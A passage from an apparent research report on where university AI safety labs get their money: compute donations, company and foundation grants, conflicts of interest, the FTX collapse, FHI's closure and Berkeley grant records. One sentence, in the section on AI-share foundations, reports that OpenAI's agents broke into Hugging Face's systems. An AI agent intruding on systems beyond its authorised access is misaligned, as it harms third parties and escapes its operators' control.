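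AI companies also run programmes for outside researchers. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 of API credits, and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program has given credits for work on safety and alignment. A thousand dollars is very little compared with the $600,000 budget of the hypothetical lab in the first section, but it might help a doctoral student with no budget.

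The terms of company support may matter more than the amount. Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' researcher access programmes are an inadequate substitute for independent access, partly because they lack independence from the companies' incentives. A professor whose account the company can close has some reason to be careful about what she publishes, even if she could replace the credits for almost nothing.

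Some awards combine several kinds of support. Schmidt Sciences offered the first grantees of its AI safety programme money, computing from the Center for AI Safety and access to OpenAI's models. A lab could therefore have received support from all three organisations for one project, with only the money counted in Schmidt Sciences' funding total.

### NVIDIA's commitment to British research

In mid-October 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing resources "valued at $250 million" for work on the safety and security of AI agents. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports the pledge as $50 million a year for five years. The Alignment Project's £27 million is much smaller.

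According to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026), NVIDIA's $250 million will give researchers time on machines that its cloud partners run in Britain, but the company had yet to choose the suppliers or settle the commercial terms. None of the money is a payment to a university. Most of the capacity is for the British safety research community in general. The rest is for named projects, including the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), led by Oxford; the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), led by University College London; and work at Imperial College London on safety engineering and robotics.

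NVIDIA didn't publish an amount for any of them. Carrillo's report for Imperial's student newspaper, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026), adds that the college had not said which projects or departments would benefit.

The public money for the same two labs is much better documented. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, announced in June that the labs would share up to £60 million. Each gets about £8 million at first, with more to follow after an assessment in autumn 2026. £2 million per lab is for at least ten doctoral students. The in-kind support is still vague; Computer Weekly reports that the labs will also have access to public computing "worth tens of millions of pounds".

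In a rough calculation, NVIDIA's share of BOLD's resources depends heavily on the missing figures. Ntumba, in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, gives the lab's government funding as £30 million, or £5 million a year over six years if all of it arrives. If BOLD got 2% of NVIDIA's annual computing, worth about £740,000 at $1.35 to the pound, the company would supply 13% of the combined total. If BOLD got 10%, that share would be 43%. Both percentages use NVIDIA's own valuation and exclude the public computing.

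BOLD, a public grant, may not belong in a total for safety research. UKRI describes the grant's aims as new learning algorithms, AI that works alongside people, and robots. An analyst might count NVIDIA's computing because the company calls it safety support, and leave out BOLD because UKRI doesn't. The lab would then appear to depend entirely on a company for its safety work.

NVIDIA also has commercial interests in the research. Some of the work will use OpenShell and Sentry, its technologies for securing AI agents. Under the University of California's tests, that could make the support a sponsored award, though British universities have their own rules. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the company also planned to invest in five British startups.

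The table sets out what an outsider can find about each kind of in-kind support.

| Support | Where it appears | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety cluster | Papers' acknowledgments; grants to the Center | Hours and value for each lab |
| Company API credits | Some papers' acknowledgments | Most recipients and amounts |
| Early or deeper access to models | Some papers and company reports | The terms, and any dollar value |
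| NVIDIA's commitment | The company's announcement; news reports | Amounts for each lab; the cost to NVIDIA |
| Company staff time | Authors' affiliations | Hours, and helpers who aren't authors |

Manifund mentions NVIDIA's commitment in its funder bulletin but leaves the company out of its main table. At $50 million a year, NVIDIA would rank above Schmidt Sciences, which Manifund expects to give $20 million to AI safety in 2026. Once the computing is available, freedom of information requests could show how many GPU-hours each university received.

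American records are weaker. The national survey of university research counts spending, so it leaves out chips that a lab uses for free. The tax authorities tell charities to leave donated services and the free use of equipment out of the contributions they report on Form 990. The National Science Foundation (NSF) asks grant applicants to disclose in-kind support, and estimate its value, if it is worth $5,000 or more and requires a commitment of their time. NSF doesn't publish those disclosures, which might be the best data anywhere on the subject.

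### What an hour of computing is worth

Suppose a lab gets $360,000 a year from a foundation and $240,000 from NSF, so philanthropy provides 60% of its outside cash. The lab also uses 100,000 GPU-hours of donated computing, about what 11 chips supply running all year. Each hour costs the supplier $1 in electricity, equipment and staff, and the supplier's list price is $4. The donation is worth $100,000 at cost and $400,000 at list price.

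The effect on philanthropy's share depends on who donated the computing.

| Value of the donated computing | Total support | Philanthropy's share if a company donated it | Philanthropy's share if a foundation-funded nonprofit donated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $600,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Supplier's cost, $100,000 | $700,000 | 51% | 66% |
| List price, $400,000 | $1,000,000 | 36% | 76% |

If computing is valued at list price, the same lab could be 36% or 76% philanthropically funded with the same cash income. Leaving out the computing gives 60%, the figure someone working from grant lists would report.

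None of the three values is right for every purpose. Zero is wrong for a lab whose experiments wouldn't run without the chips. The supplier's cost is a fair measure of what the donor gave up, but outsiders seldom know it. A company with idle machines might give up little more than the cost of electricity, while one that turned away paying customers would lose the full rental price. NVIDIA's cost is even harder to estimate. The company kept about three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit in fiscal 2025, so supplying its own hardware would cost it far less than the sale price. But if it pays cloud partners their normal rates, the commitment could cost it close to $250 million in cash.

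List price is the easiest value to find, and donors have reason to prefer it because it makes their gifts look larger. American accounting rules generally require nonprofits to record donated goods at fair value, roughly what they would sell for. For computing, that should usually be below list price, since large customers negotiate discounts. Prices also change over a long commitment. If the price of an hour of computing halved by the fourth year, $50 million would buy twice as many hours as in the first, so a lab's computing could double while its recorded support stayed the same.

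The best value for measuring dependence is often what the lab would pay to replace the support, because researchers use more of something when it's free. If the donation ended, this lab might decide that only 30,000 of its 100,000 hours were worth buying, and find them at a discounted $2 an hour. The replacement value would then be $60,000, and philanthropy's share would be 55% if the donor is a company or 64% if it's a nonprofit. An analyst would have to ask the professor how many hours the lab would buy and at what price.

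A study should at least report cash and in-kind support separately, and give the number of GPU-hours where possible. Readers can then apply a different price to, say, 100,000 GPU-hours, which they can't do if the study reports only "$1 million of total support".

Model access doesn't fit this method. A model that the company doesn't sell has no list price, and letting one more researcher use it may cost the company almost nothing. An academic lab's project could still depend on that access, so it's more useful to ask whether the lab could do the same research with a different model.

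### Company grants, fellowships and gifts

Companies also fund university safety labs. A well-known past example is OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme announced in December 2023 for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It offered academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and other research expenses. OpenAI broke up the team behind the programme in May 2024.

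Part of the $10 million came from Eric Schmidt, so the company didn't fund the programme alone. Rylan Schaeffer, an author of the AI governance paper discussed earlier, acknowledged a Superalignment grant. A reader would naturally class that grant as company funding, but some of it may have come from Schmidt, whose fortune also funds Schmidt Sciences.

The Frontier Model Forum's fund combines company and philanthropic money more openly. Its *AI Safety Fund* page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as company backers. The philanthropic backers include Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The page doesn't break down the total by source, so the companies' share could be small or large.

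In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced grants totaling more than $5 million to 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals. Four were universities: Caltech, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto. If each received the average award, they got about $1.8 million together, but the awards may have varied a lot. The fund behind these grants probably won't support many more labs. Manifund found no new recipients in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down.

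Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data for AI developers, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. Researchers in the United States and Britain can apply at any time. The money goes to their institution, so a university should have a record of each award. The fund covers researchers' hours, API costs, conference travel and the time of experts from Mercor's platform. The expert time raises the valuation problem again. Suppose a $100,000 award includes $50,000 of expert time at Mercor's usual price, and Mercor pays those experts $35,000. The award is worth $100,000 at list price, $85,000 at Mercor's cost, or $50,000 if the analyst counts only cash.

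Other companies give gifts, such as Amazon's research awards, which typically combine unrestricted cash with credits for Amazon's cloud. Sharon Li won one in 2022. The university may record the cash in its fundraising ledger, while the credits may go straight to the professor's cloud account. A records request to the fundraising office would then turn up only the cash.

### Joint appointments and internships

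A professor's part-time job at an AI company is a tie that grant lists don't show. In a typical joint appointment, the professor keeps the university post at reduced pay and the company pays a second salary. Consulting is less formal, and many American universities allow about one day a week of it. Some professors start companies or sit on boards. Zico Kolter, for example, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 while heading Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. The AI governance paper lists Sanmi Koyejo at both Stanford and Virtue AI, an AI security company. His funding acknowledgment names a Google award, but Virtue AI appears only in his affiliation.

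A professor's joint appointment with a company can help pay for a lab even if the company gives the lab no money. If a professor earning $180,000 goes half-time at the university, the university saves $90,000, and it might spend some of that on the lab's students or on someone to teach the professor's classes. The company may also let the professor run experiments on its machines. A student working on those experiments depends on the company more than the lab's accounts show.

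Many doctoral students in machine learning also spend a summer as interns at a company, which pays them directly. If a lab normally pays each student $12,000 for the summer, three internships save it $36,000, or 6% of a $600,000 budget. The students may come back with a paper, a job offer and friends at the company. All of this affects how a lab works, but it's hard to say how much of it counts as funding.

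Universities usually require professors to report outside work, but they rarely publish the reports. The main public sources are CVs and papers, especially NeurIPS papers, because that conference has a wider disclosure rule. Abdalla and Abdalla's broader measure combined grants with past jobs and internships. A separate column for current outside jobs would be more informative for measuring dependence, since a second salary isn't part of the lab's budget.

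### Foundations that hold AI shares

The OpenAI Foundation is hard to classify because it gives money away like other philanthropic funders but is also tied to an AI company. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that it holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion, and can appoint the company's board. If it gave away 1% of that stake in a year, the $1.3 billion would exceed what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

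Universities so far have little information about the foundation's funding plans. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", a programme that includes model safety as well as defences against biological and cyber attacks. Safety researchers have no way to apply. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the programme, and Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety work, moved to the foundation in July.

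Whether a study counts the OpenAI Foundation as philanthropy or industry could decide the result for a lab that receives one of the foundation's grants. Suppose a lab has $300,000 from the OpenAI Foundation, $300,000 from NSF and a $100,000 gift from Google. If the foundation counts as philanthropy, philanthropy supplies 43% of the lab's funding and companies supply 14%. If it counts as industry, philanthropy supplies nothing and companies supply 57%. Publishing both results would be clearer than publishing one and mentioning the choice only in a footnote.

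Anthropic is creating something similar. It plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, a stake that would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, so it won't have to publish its grants. Anthropic says most of its safety research will stay inside the company, so the fund may do little for university labs. Donations from Anthropic's employees could matter more. Olson reports that about half of them take part in a scheme that matches their donations, and early staff could get a $3 match from the company for each $1 they gave.

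Donors who don't run AI companies can still owe their wealth to them. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Stan's example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood's funder, Coefficient Giving, expects the next wave of donations to come from the owners of companies like OpenAI.

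Counting donors separately can understate a university lab's financial risk if their wealth depends on the same assets. For example, a lab might receive $250,000 from each of three donors and $250,000 from NSF. If AI shares make up 80% of each donor's wealth and the shares halve in price, each donor becomes 40% poorer. If the donors cut their giving in proportion, the lab loses $300,000 at once, or 30% of its funding.

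One argument for holding such shares is that they gain value when AI companies do well, which may be when AI is advancing fastest and safety research is most urgent. Some philanthropists call this "mission hedging". It works less well if the shares crash for reasons unrelated to safety, since academic labs would still have students to pay.

### Is the money independent?

The harsher criticism is that funders' shares in AI companies compromise the research itself. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, alleged in a post on X that Good Ventures' stake in the company had grown from $500 million early in 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and made up most of the foundation's portfolio. Bass concluded that the organisations Good Ventures funds can't judge Anthropic independently, because they would lose their funding if the company failed. Bass was mainly criticising METR, a nonprofit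 that tests AI models, but the argument would apply equally to a professor with a Good Ventures grant.

Bass's valuation figures are unconfirmed, but readers can eventually check them against Good Ventures' Form 990-PF, which reports the foundation's investments as well as its grants.

A conflict of interest is more plausible in Good Ventures' choice of grants than in the findings of any one lab it funds. Suppose a lab published a finding that cut Anthropic's value by 1%. Good Ventures would lose $77 million on a stake of $7.7 billion. If it then reduced all its grants by 1%, a lab that receives $600,000 a year from it would lose $6,000, which is a weak reason to suppress a result that could make a professor's career. The foundation has much more at stake than the lab, and it chooses which research to fund. Because it's a charity, Moskovitz and Tuna couldn't keep the gain if Anthropic prospered,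 but the foundation would have more to give away.

Coefficient Giving has a related conflict because it invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies whose work it considers useful. Under a policy it adopted on October 22, 2026, the shares will by default go immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets, and neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep them. The aim is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work "credibly independent", according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

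This policy gives up real control, since Coefficient Giving could otherwise sell successful investments and spend the proceeds on AI safety. But the policy covers shares from Coefficient Giving's future investments, so it wouldn't by itself remove an Anthropic stake that Good Ventures already had. It also applies only "by default", which allows exceptions.

Giving the shares to a malaria charity does not remove every financial interest either. Coefficient Giving has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years. If the charity made $100 million from the shares, Coefficient Giving might cut its grants to the charity by $100 million and spend that money elsewhere. This benefit would be indirect and years away, so it would probably influence Coefficient Giving much less than owning the shares would.

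Some funders avoid the problem by refusing AI industry money. The Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit with a Swedish sister organisation, pools donations from more than a dozen donors and takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees. It planned to raise about $100 million in 2026. But the grantees it names are policy institutes and a safety centre in Singapore, and it doesn't accept unsolicited requests. A professor who wanted to avoid AI wealth altogether would have fewer foundations to approach and would probably rely more on government funding.

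## Evidence from funders that withdrew

Occasionally a foundation stops funding a lab, and outsiders can see how much of the money other funders replace. The foundation's share of the lab's budget doesn't show what the lab would do without that funding. Withdrawals are most informative when they are sudden and happen for reasons unrelated to the labs. If a funder drops a lab because its work was disappointing, the lab's reputation may make it hard to raise money even when plenty is available.

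Looking only at the labs that lost funding can give a misleading estimate of the effect. Suppose a foundation collapses, and over two years the ten labs it supported shrink from an average of eight researchers to seven. Ten similar labs with other funders grow from eight to ten. The affected labs would probably have grown too, so the collapse probably left them with an average of about three fewer researchers than they would otherwise have had. This estimate requires staff records from before and after the collapse, two groups of labs that had been growing at similar rates, and no other event that affected only one group. Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind on AI safety labs.

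### The FTX Future Fund's university grants

The collapse of the FTX Future Fund is the closest the field has had to a natural experiment. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the fund in February 2022. By June, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The fund's staff resigned the same day and warned that the fund probably wouldn't honour its commitments.

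Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) counted more than $13 million for university-linked research, including grants of over $100,000 to at least 20 researchers at top universities. Much of this was for subjects other than AI safety, such as pandemics and economic growth. The fund's public announcements include at least seven university projects on AI risk, worth $4.04 million in total.

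| Researcher | University | Amount announced | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lionel Levine | Cornell | $1,500,000 | Alignment theory |
| Anca Dragan | UC Berkeley | $800,000 | Algorithms that learn human values |
| Sergey Levine | UC Berkeley | $600,000 | Deception and persuasion by language models |
| Olle Häggström | Chalmers | $380,000 | Existential risk and AI, including policy work |
| Gabriel Recchia | Cambridge | $380,000 | Models that find flaws in other models' arguments |
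| Daniel Brown | Utah | $280,000 | Checking whether an AI system's values match people's |
| Claudia Shi | Columbia | $100,000 | Research assistants for a doctoral student |

The announcements don't show how much of this money had reached the universities by November. Some of it may never have arrived.

The best-documented loss is that of Korbinian Kettnaker, who had just started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge. He was expecting $158,000 from the fund, which hadn't yet paid him. His college gave him until January 31 to find other money. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold and left on February 1, whereas a tenured professor who lost the same sum would still have had a salary.

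Grantees who had already been paid had to decide whether to keep the money. Under US bankruptcy law, FTX's administrators could try to recover payments made in the 90 days before the filing. One student told Reuters about trying to return more than $150,000, while a lawyer who had heard from about a dozen larger recipients expected many to wait. BERI, the nonprofit that provides services to university researchers, returned all its FTX money. Stanford also promised to return everything (Pollard and Randles, 2023, *Stanford University will return ‘entirety’ of gifts alleged to total $5.5 million*), but those gifts were largely for pandemic research.

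The two-year deadline for most recovery lawsuits passed in November 2024 without an extension, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Some grantees therefore probably kept their money, and counting announced grants would overstate their losses.

### Who replaced the FTX money

Within weeks of FTX's collapse, Open Philanthropy invited applications from FTX grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or building the effective altruism community. Grantees could apply if they had never been paid or if they wanted to set money aside to return. Open Philanthropy planned to judge applications by its usual standard, which it expected to rise, while giving some weight to stability. It warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them.

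At least one university lab got money this way. Open Philanthropy recommended $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research at the University of Maryland on how neural networks generalise, saying the funding was for grantees affected by FTX's collapse. That is about $117,000 a year, which would pay for one doctoral student and part of another in the hypothetical lab from the first section. Goldstein isn't among the seven researchers in the table, and the fraction of his FTX funding that Open Philanthropy replaced can't be calculated without the size of the original grant.

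The programme's total is also unclear. Open Philanthropy lists $753,162 for individuals' career transitions but records many other recipients, such as organisations, on separate pages. Five months after the call, a reader asked in the same forum thread how much the programme had granted, and nobody seems to have answered.

Two other grants, both from Open Philanthropy, may have replaced FTX funding, but neither grant's entry mentions FTX. The $342,645 grant for Lionel Levine's research at Cornell is 23% of what FTX had promised him. *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* (2025) records a $775,000 gift to Dragan's lab, or 97% of the FTX amount, made more than two years after the collapse. If Open Philanthropy would have made that gift even without the collapse, it did not replace the FTX grant, because Dragan's lab could have had both.

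The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit outside academia, was better able to give up its FTX grant. It set the money aside and later returned it, less expenses. ARC's *Funding from FTX* explains that the decision was fairly easy because ARC had spent little of the grant and other supporters were happy to replace the money.

Where there is evidence that a university lab replaced its lost funding, the money came from another philanthropic funder. Goldstein, at least, could therefore replace FTX's money, but this doesn't show that a lab could replace philanthropic funding altogether. The change may also have increased concentration, since a lab with grants from both FTX and Open Philanthropy would afterwards have had only Open Philanthropy.

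The FTX collapse was a poor test of dependence in other ways too. The fund had existed for only nine months, so most labs had probably not hired staff who relied on its money. Open Philanthropy was raising its standards for grants at the same time, which made the money harder to replace. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy filing, and the interest in AI that followed probably made the money easier to replace. A safety lab that grew in 2023 could still have grown much more with its FTX grant.

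### The Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on April 16, 2024, and a shortage of donors doesn't seem to have been the main reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with money from James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, and it became one of the first academic groups to study catastrophic risks from AI. According to FHI's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

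Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how, early in the pandemic, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit wanted to expand a COVID-19 forecasting project to the whole world. Philanthropists offered the money, but the university's procedures made it too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion didn't happen. FHI also asked its biggest donor, Open Philanthropy, to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received.

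Former staff believed the university was deliberately obstructing them. But many universities restricted hiring in 2020 because of the pandemic, and FHI had made enemies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, criticised Bostrom's management when he resigned in 2021. The university hasn't publicly explained its decision in any detail, so it's unclear how much each of these causes contributed.

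The faculty had stopped FHI from fundraising, so a fall in its grant income after 2020 would not show that donors had lost interest. Its philanthropic funders were still willing to fund work at Oxford. In March 2025, less than a year after FHI closed, Good Ventures made its grant of more than £4 million to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in another part of the university. Toby Ord, one of FHI's senior researchers, moved to the initiative.

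The end of the contracts is well documented, but its effect on research is harder to establish. Some former staff continued similar work elsewhere, and part of FHI had already left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. A fair test would track the later work of everyone FHI employed in 2020, including administrators and less famous researchers, and compare it with that of staff at a similar institute. A university group like FHI may find a new donor more easily than a new host university.

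### The federal grant cuts of 2025

In 2025 the US government, which pays for about two-thirds of computer science research at American universities, withdrew some of its research funding. NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants that spring, many of them for work on diversity or misinformation. The administration also cut off most of Harvard's federal research money, until a judge ruled in September that this was unlawful. At the end of July, NSF suspended about 300 grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, and about two weeks later another judge ordered it to restore them.

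Cuts to a whole university are more useful for measuring dependence than cuts to a topic. NSF cancelled many grants because of their subject, so the labs that lost them differed from the labs that didn't. At Harvard, a lab could lose its grants whatever it studied. A researcher could compare safety labs there with similar labs at universities that kept their grants, and check whether labs with foundation money kept more students.

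Nobody appears to have done this, and no published account seems to describe a safety lab that dismissed staff or changed topics because of the cuts. The effects might be small. Harvard spent $250 million of its own money to keep research going, and two weeks was probably too short for a UCLA lab to lose anyone. The White House also favoured AI, proposing in its 2026 budget request to cut NSF by more than half while keeping the agency's AI spending roughly level. Labs that study bias in algorithms were probably more exposed to the cuts than those that study how neural networks work.

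Medical research provides better evidence on how gaps in federal funding affect staff. Tham and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, used university payment records and tax data to follow people in labs whose National Institutes of Health grants were renewed late. In labs with only one such grant, a gap of more than 30 days made workers 3 percentage points (40%) more likely to have no US job afterwards. About half of those with no US job seem to have left the country for good.

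The staff in that study were vulnerable because their labs had a single major grant, and staff at a safety lab with a single foundation grant might be too. But a machine learning student who loses a stipend can often get a well-paid job at an AI company. Safety labs could therefore lose people faster than medical labs do, with less harm to the people who leave. Some of those people would continue to work on safety.

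Foundations might also fill a gap in government funding. If NSF's current delays in awarding grants lead a safety lab to turn to Coefficient Giving for $300,000, philanthropy's share of the lab's funding will rise, and the new share will overstate how much the lab depended on philanthropy beforehand.

### The Future of Life Institute's PhD fellowship

The Future of Life Institute's fellowship funds doctoral students who work on existential risks from AI. Manifund reports that the institute isn't accepting applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme. This pause doesn't mean it has stopped paying existing fellows. The students who miss out would have started their fellowships in 2027, so it's too early to look for an effect on their careers or papers.

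The institute could already use its records of earlier applicants to compare students who narrowly won a fellowship with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be similar in most other ways. If 18 of 20 winners and 14 of 20 near-misses were working on AI safety three years later, the fellowship would appear to have kept 20% of its winners in the field. Another 70% would have been there anyway. But with so few people, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, and the institute has typically chosen only a handful of fellows a year.

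Students and professors who need other funding will face stiff competition. AISI funded 60 of the more than 800 applications it received in the first round of the Alignment Project. Grantmaking.ai, a smaller programme under Manifund, funded 33 projects out of 581 applications. These rates don't show what happened to rejected applicants, some of whom surely found money elsewhere.

Replacement money also has to arrive in time. Schmidt Sciences was due to announce the results of two calls for safety research proposals in summer 2026 but hadn't by November 1. The US government's AI Forge programme then had a second round open to American universities. Either might eventually replace a lost grant, but Kettnaker had 81 days between FTX's bankruptcy filing and his college's deadline.

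### What researchers say they would do

No published survey appears to have asked academic safety researchers what they would do without a particular funder. The nearest equivalent comes from Fast Grants, a philanthropic programme that funded COVID-19 research, often within days. In *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), its organisers Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu reported that 64% of the grantees who responded said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant.

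That figure may be too high. The respondents had received the money, knew who was asking, and might have wanted more. They were also describing projects in an emergency, when a delay of several months could make the work pointless. A safety professor might honestly say that a project "wouldn't have happened" even though a similar one would have started a year later on government money.

Researchers surveying safety labs would get better answers by asking about specific decisions. They could ask professors which posts they would cut if a named grant ended next June, which funders they would approach, and how much money those funders would probably provide within a year. Someone other than the funder should collect the answers. The researchers could then return to the labs that lost a grant and check how accurate the predictions were.

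### Whether funders change what academics study

A lab can replace a lost grant in full and still end up doing different research, if that is what the new funder wants. FHI's early history is an example from within the field. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director and sometimes studied less relevant subjects "just to pay the bills". Its first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, had European Union funding. An early appeal for private donations included the complaint that FHI had to "chase academic funding pots".

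FHI later did much more work on AI, with far more philanthropic money, but the money wasn't the only cause. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009 and found that the chapter on AI kept growing, and Sandberg writes that human enhancement had come to look less important. Donors may have allowed a change that the researchers already wanted.

Studies of other fields can separate these causes more cleanly. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers measured how far scientists would move from their previous subjects to compete for money that the National Institutes of Health had set aside for topics it chose. He found that it took a lot of money to get a scientist to change direction even slightly. This suggests that a new funder wouldn't easily turn a safety lab towards an unrelated subject. This resistance could be weaker in machine learning, where a professor can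 often use the same computers and students for a new topic, or relabel an existing project to suit the funder.

Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern studied what happened when a funder partly withdrew from a topic. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) estimates that American research in the field then fell 35% to 40% below its expected level. Most of the shortfall came in about the first two years. Researchers at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators led the recovery.

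If safety research followed the same pattern, losing a major foundation would hurt the field for a few years, and Berkeley or Stanford would recover sooner than a less famous university. But stem cell researchers could turn to other governments and to American states that wanted the work, including California, where voters approved $3 billion for it in 2004. A lab that studies whether AI systems might deceive their trainers has fewer obvious alternative funders, although with the Alignment Project and AI Forge it has more than it would have had in 2022.

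## Estimating dependence from combined records, with UC Berkeley as the example

UC Berkeley is a convenient place to combine these records because Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has made large AI safety grants there since 2016 and published most of the details. The example below is an estimate of who funded three Berkeley groups in 2025.

Berkeley's largest AI safety group is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. Its research includes how a machine could infer people's values from their behavior. Jacob Steinhardt's lab works on aligning machine learning systems, and Anca Dragan's InterACT Lab works on AI agents that operate with and around people. The estimate covers only outside money, so it excludes what Berkeley itself pays in salaries and overhead.

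### Matching the records

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both list a $2,587,634 grant for Steinhardt's lab to buy computing resources. This is one grant listed twice, like the ETH Zurich grant described earlier.

But deleting every matching amount would also remove separate grants. Open Philanthropy's Berkeley list has $330,000 for Dawn Song's research on adversarial robustness and another $330,000 for David Wagner's. The two entries have the same recipient, focus area and amount, and their titles differ only in the professor's name.

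Grants with similar titles can also support different researchers. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* records two gifts from October 2017, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* records a grant from December 2019. The 2017 gifts were for Dragan and Sergey Levine, who studied how robots misbehave when their goals are badly specified. The 2019 grant was for Steinhardt's students. Someone who mistook the grant for a renewal of the gifts and merged the records would date the start of Steinhardt's funding two years too early.

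Some grants for Berkeley labs go to other organizations. Open Philanthropy gave the university $775,000 for the InterACT Lab and gave the nonprofit BERI a companion grant of $59,400 for the same lab. Each entry mentions the other, so these are separate payments and the lab's total is $834,400.

CHAI has received much more help this way. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $705,000 over two years for work with CHAI, $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to run it, and $500,000 over two years for CHAI's interns. These three grants come to $2.33 million, which adds 13% to the $17.7 million that Open Philanthropy gave CHAI through the university in 2016, 2019 and 2021. A search for Berkeley in the recipient column would miss these three grants, as well as $100,000 for running Steinhardt's lab, which is listed under his name.

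BERI also received $713,000 for work on AI standards and risk management, which is harder to classify. A separate grant supported related work at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, but the entry doesn't show that BERI's own project was based at the university. It's safer to list the $713,000 separately than to include it in a Berkeley total.

Open Philanthropy revised CHAI's 2021 grant in April 2024, which could create another duplicate. In June 2022, EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* put the funder's support for CHAI at just over $17.1 million. The same three university grants now total $17.7 million, so the revision probably added about $600,000. Treating the old and new versions as two grants would count nearly $12 million twice.

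The grouped entry for deep learning projects was once $14,459,002 and rose to $16,604,737 in May 2025. It lists Dan Klein of Berkeley among two dozen recipients but doesn't give his amount. Klein isn't in the three groups covered here, but an estimate for the whole campus would have to count his grant as undisclosed money.

### Spreading grants over their terms

The next step is to work out how much of each grant belongs to 2025. If a grant of amount A lasts T months, and m of those months fall in the year, the usual method assigns the year

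A × m / T

Dividing a grant among calendar years by month assumes that the lab spends the money evenly, starting in the month of the award. Steinhardt's computing grant, for example, lasts 36 months from May 2025. Eight of those months fall in 2025, so that year's share is $2,587,634 × 8/36, or $575,030.

The table applies the formula to the main grants. It includes CHAI's launch grant, a small supplement from Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*, and the renewal.

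| Grant | Awarded | Amount | Term | Assigned to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI launch | August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $0 |
| Levine and Dragan | October 2017 | $1,450,016 | 4 years | $0 |
| CHAI supplement | November 2019 | $200,000 | 2 years | $0 |
| Steinhardt's students | December 2019 | $1,111,000 | 3 years | $0 |
| CHAI renewal | January 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years | $2,391,049 |
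| InterACT Lab | February 2025 | $775,000 | 2 years (assumed) | $355,208 |
| InterACT Lab, through BERI | February 2025 (assumed) | $59,400 | 2 years (assumed) | $27,225 |
| Steinhardt's computing | May 2025 | $2,587,634 | 3 years | $575,030 |

The 2025 column adds up to $3.35 million. Counting whole grants by award date would give $3.42 million, but the totals are close only by coincidence. By award date, CHAI would have received nothing in 2025, although it was probably spending more of Open Philanthropy's money that year than the other two groups combined. For 2024, the three groups' total would be zero by award date, compared with $2.39 million after spreading.

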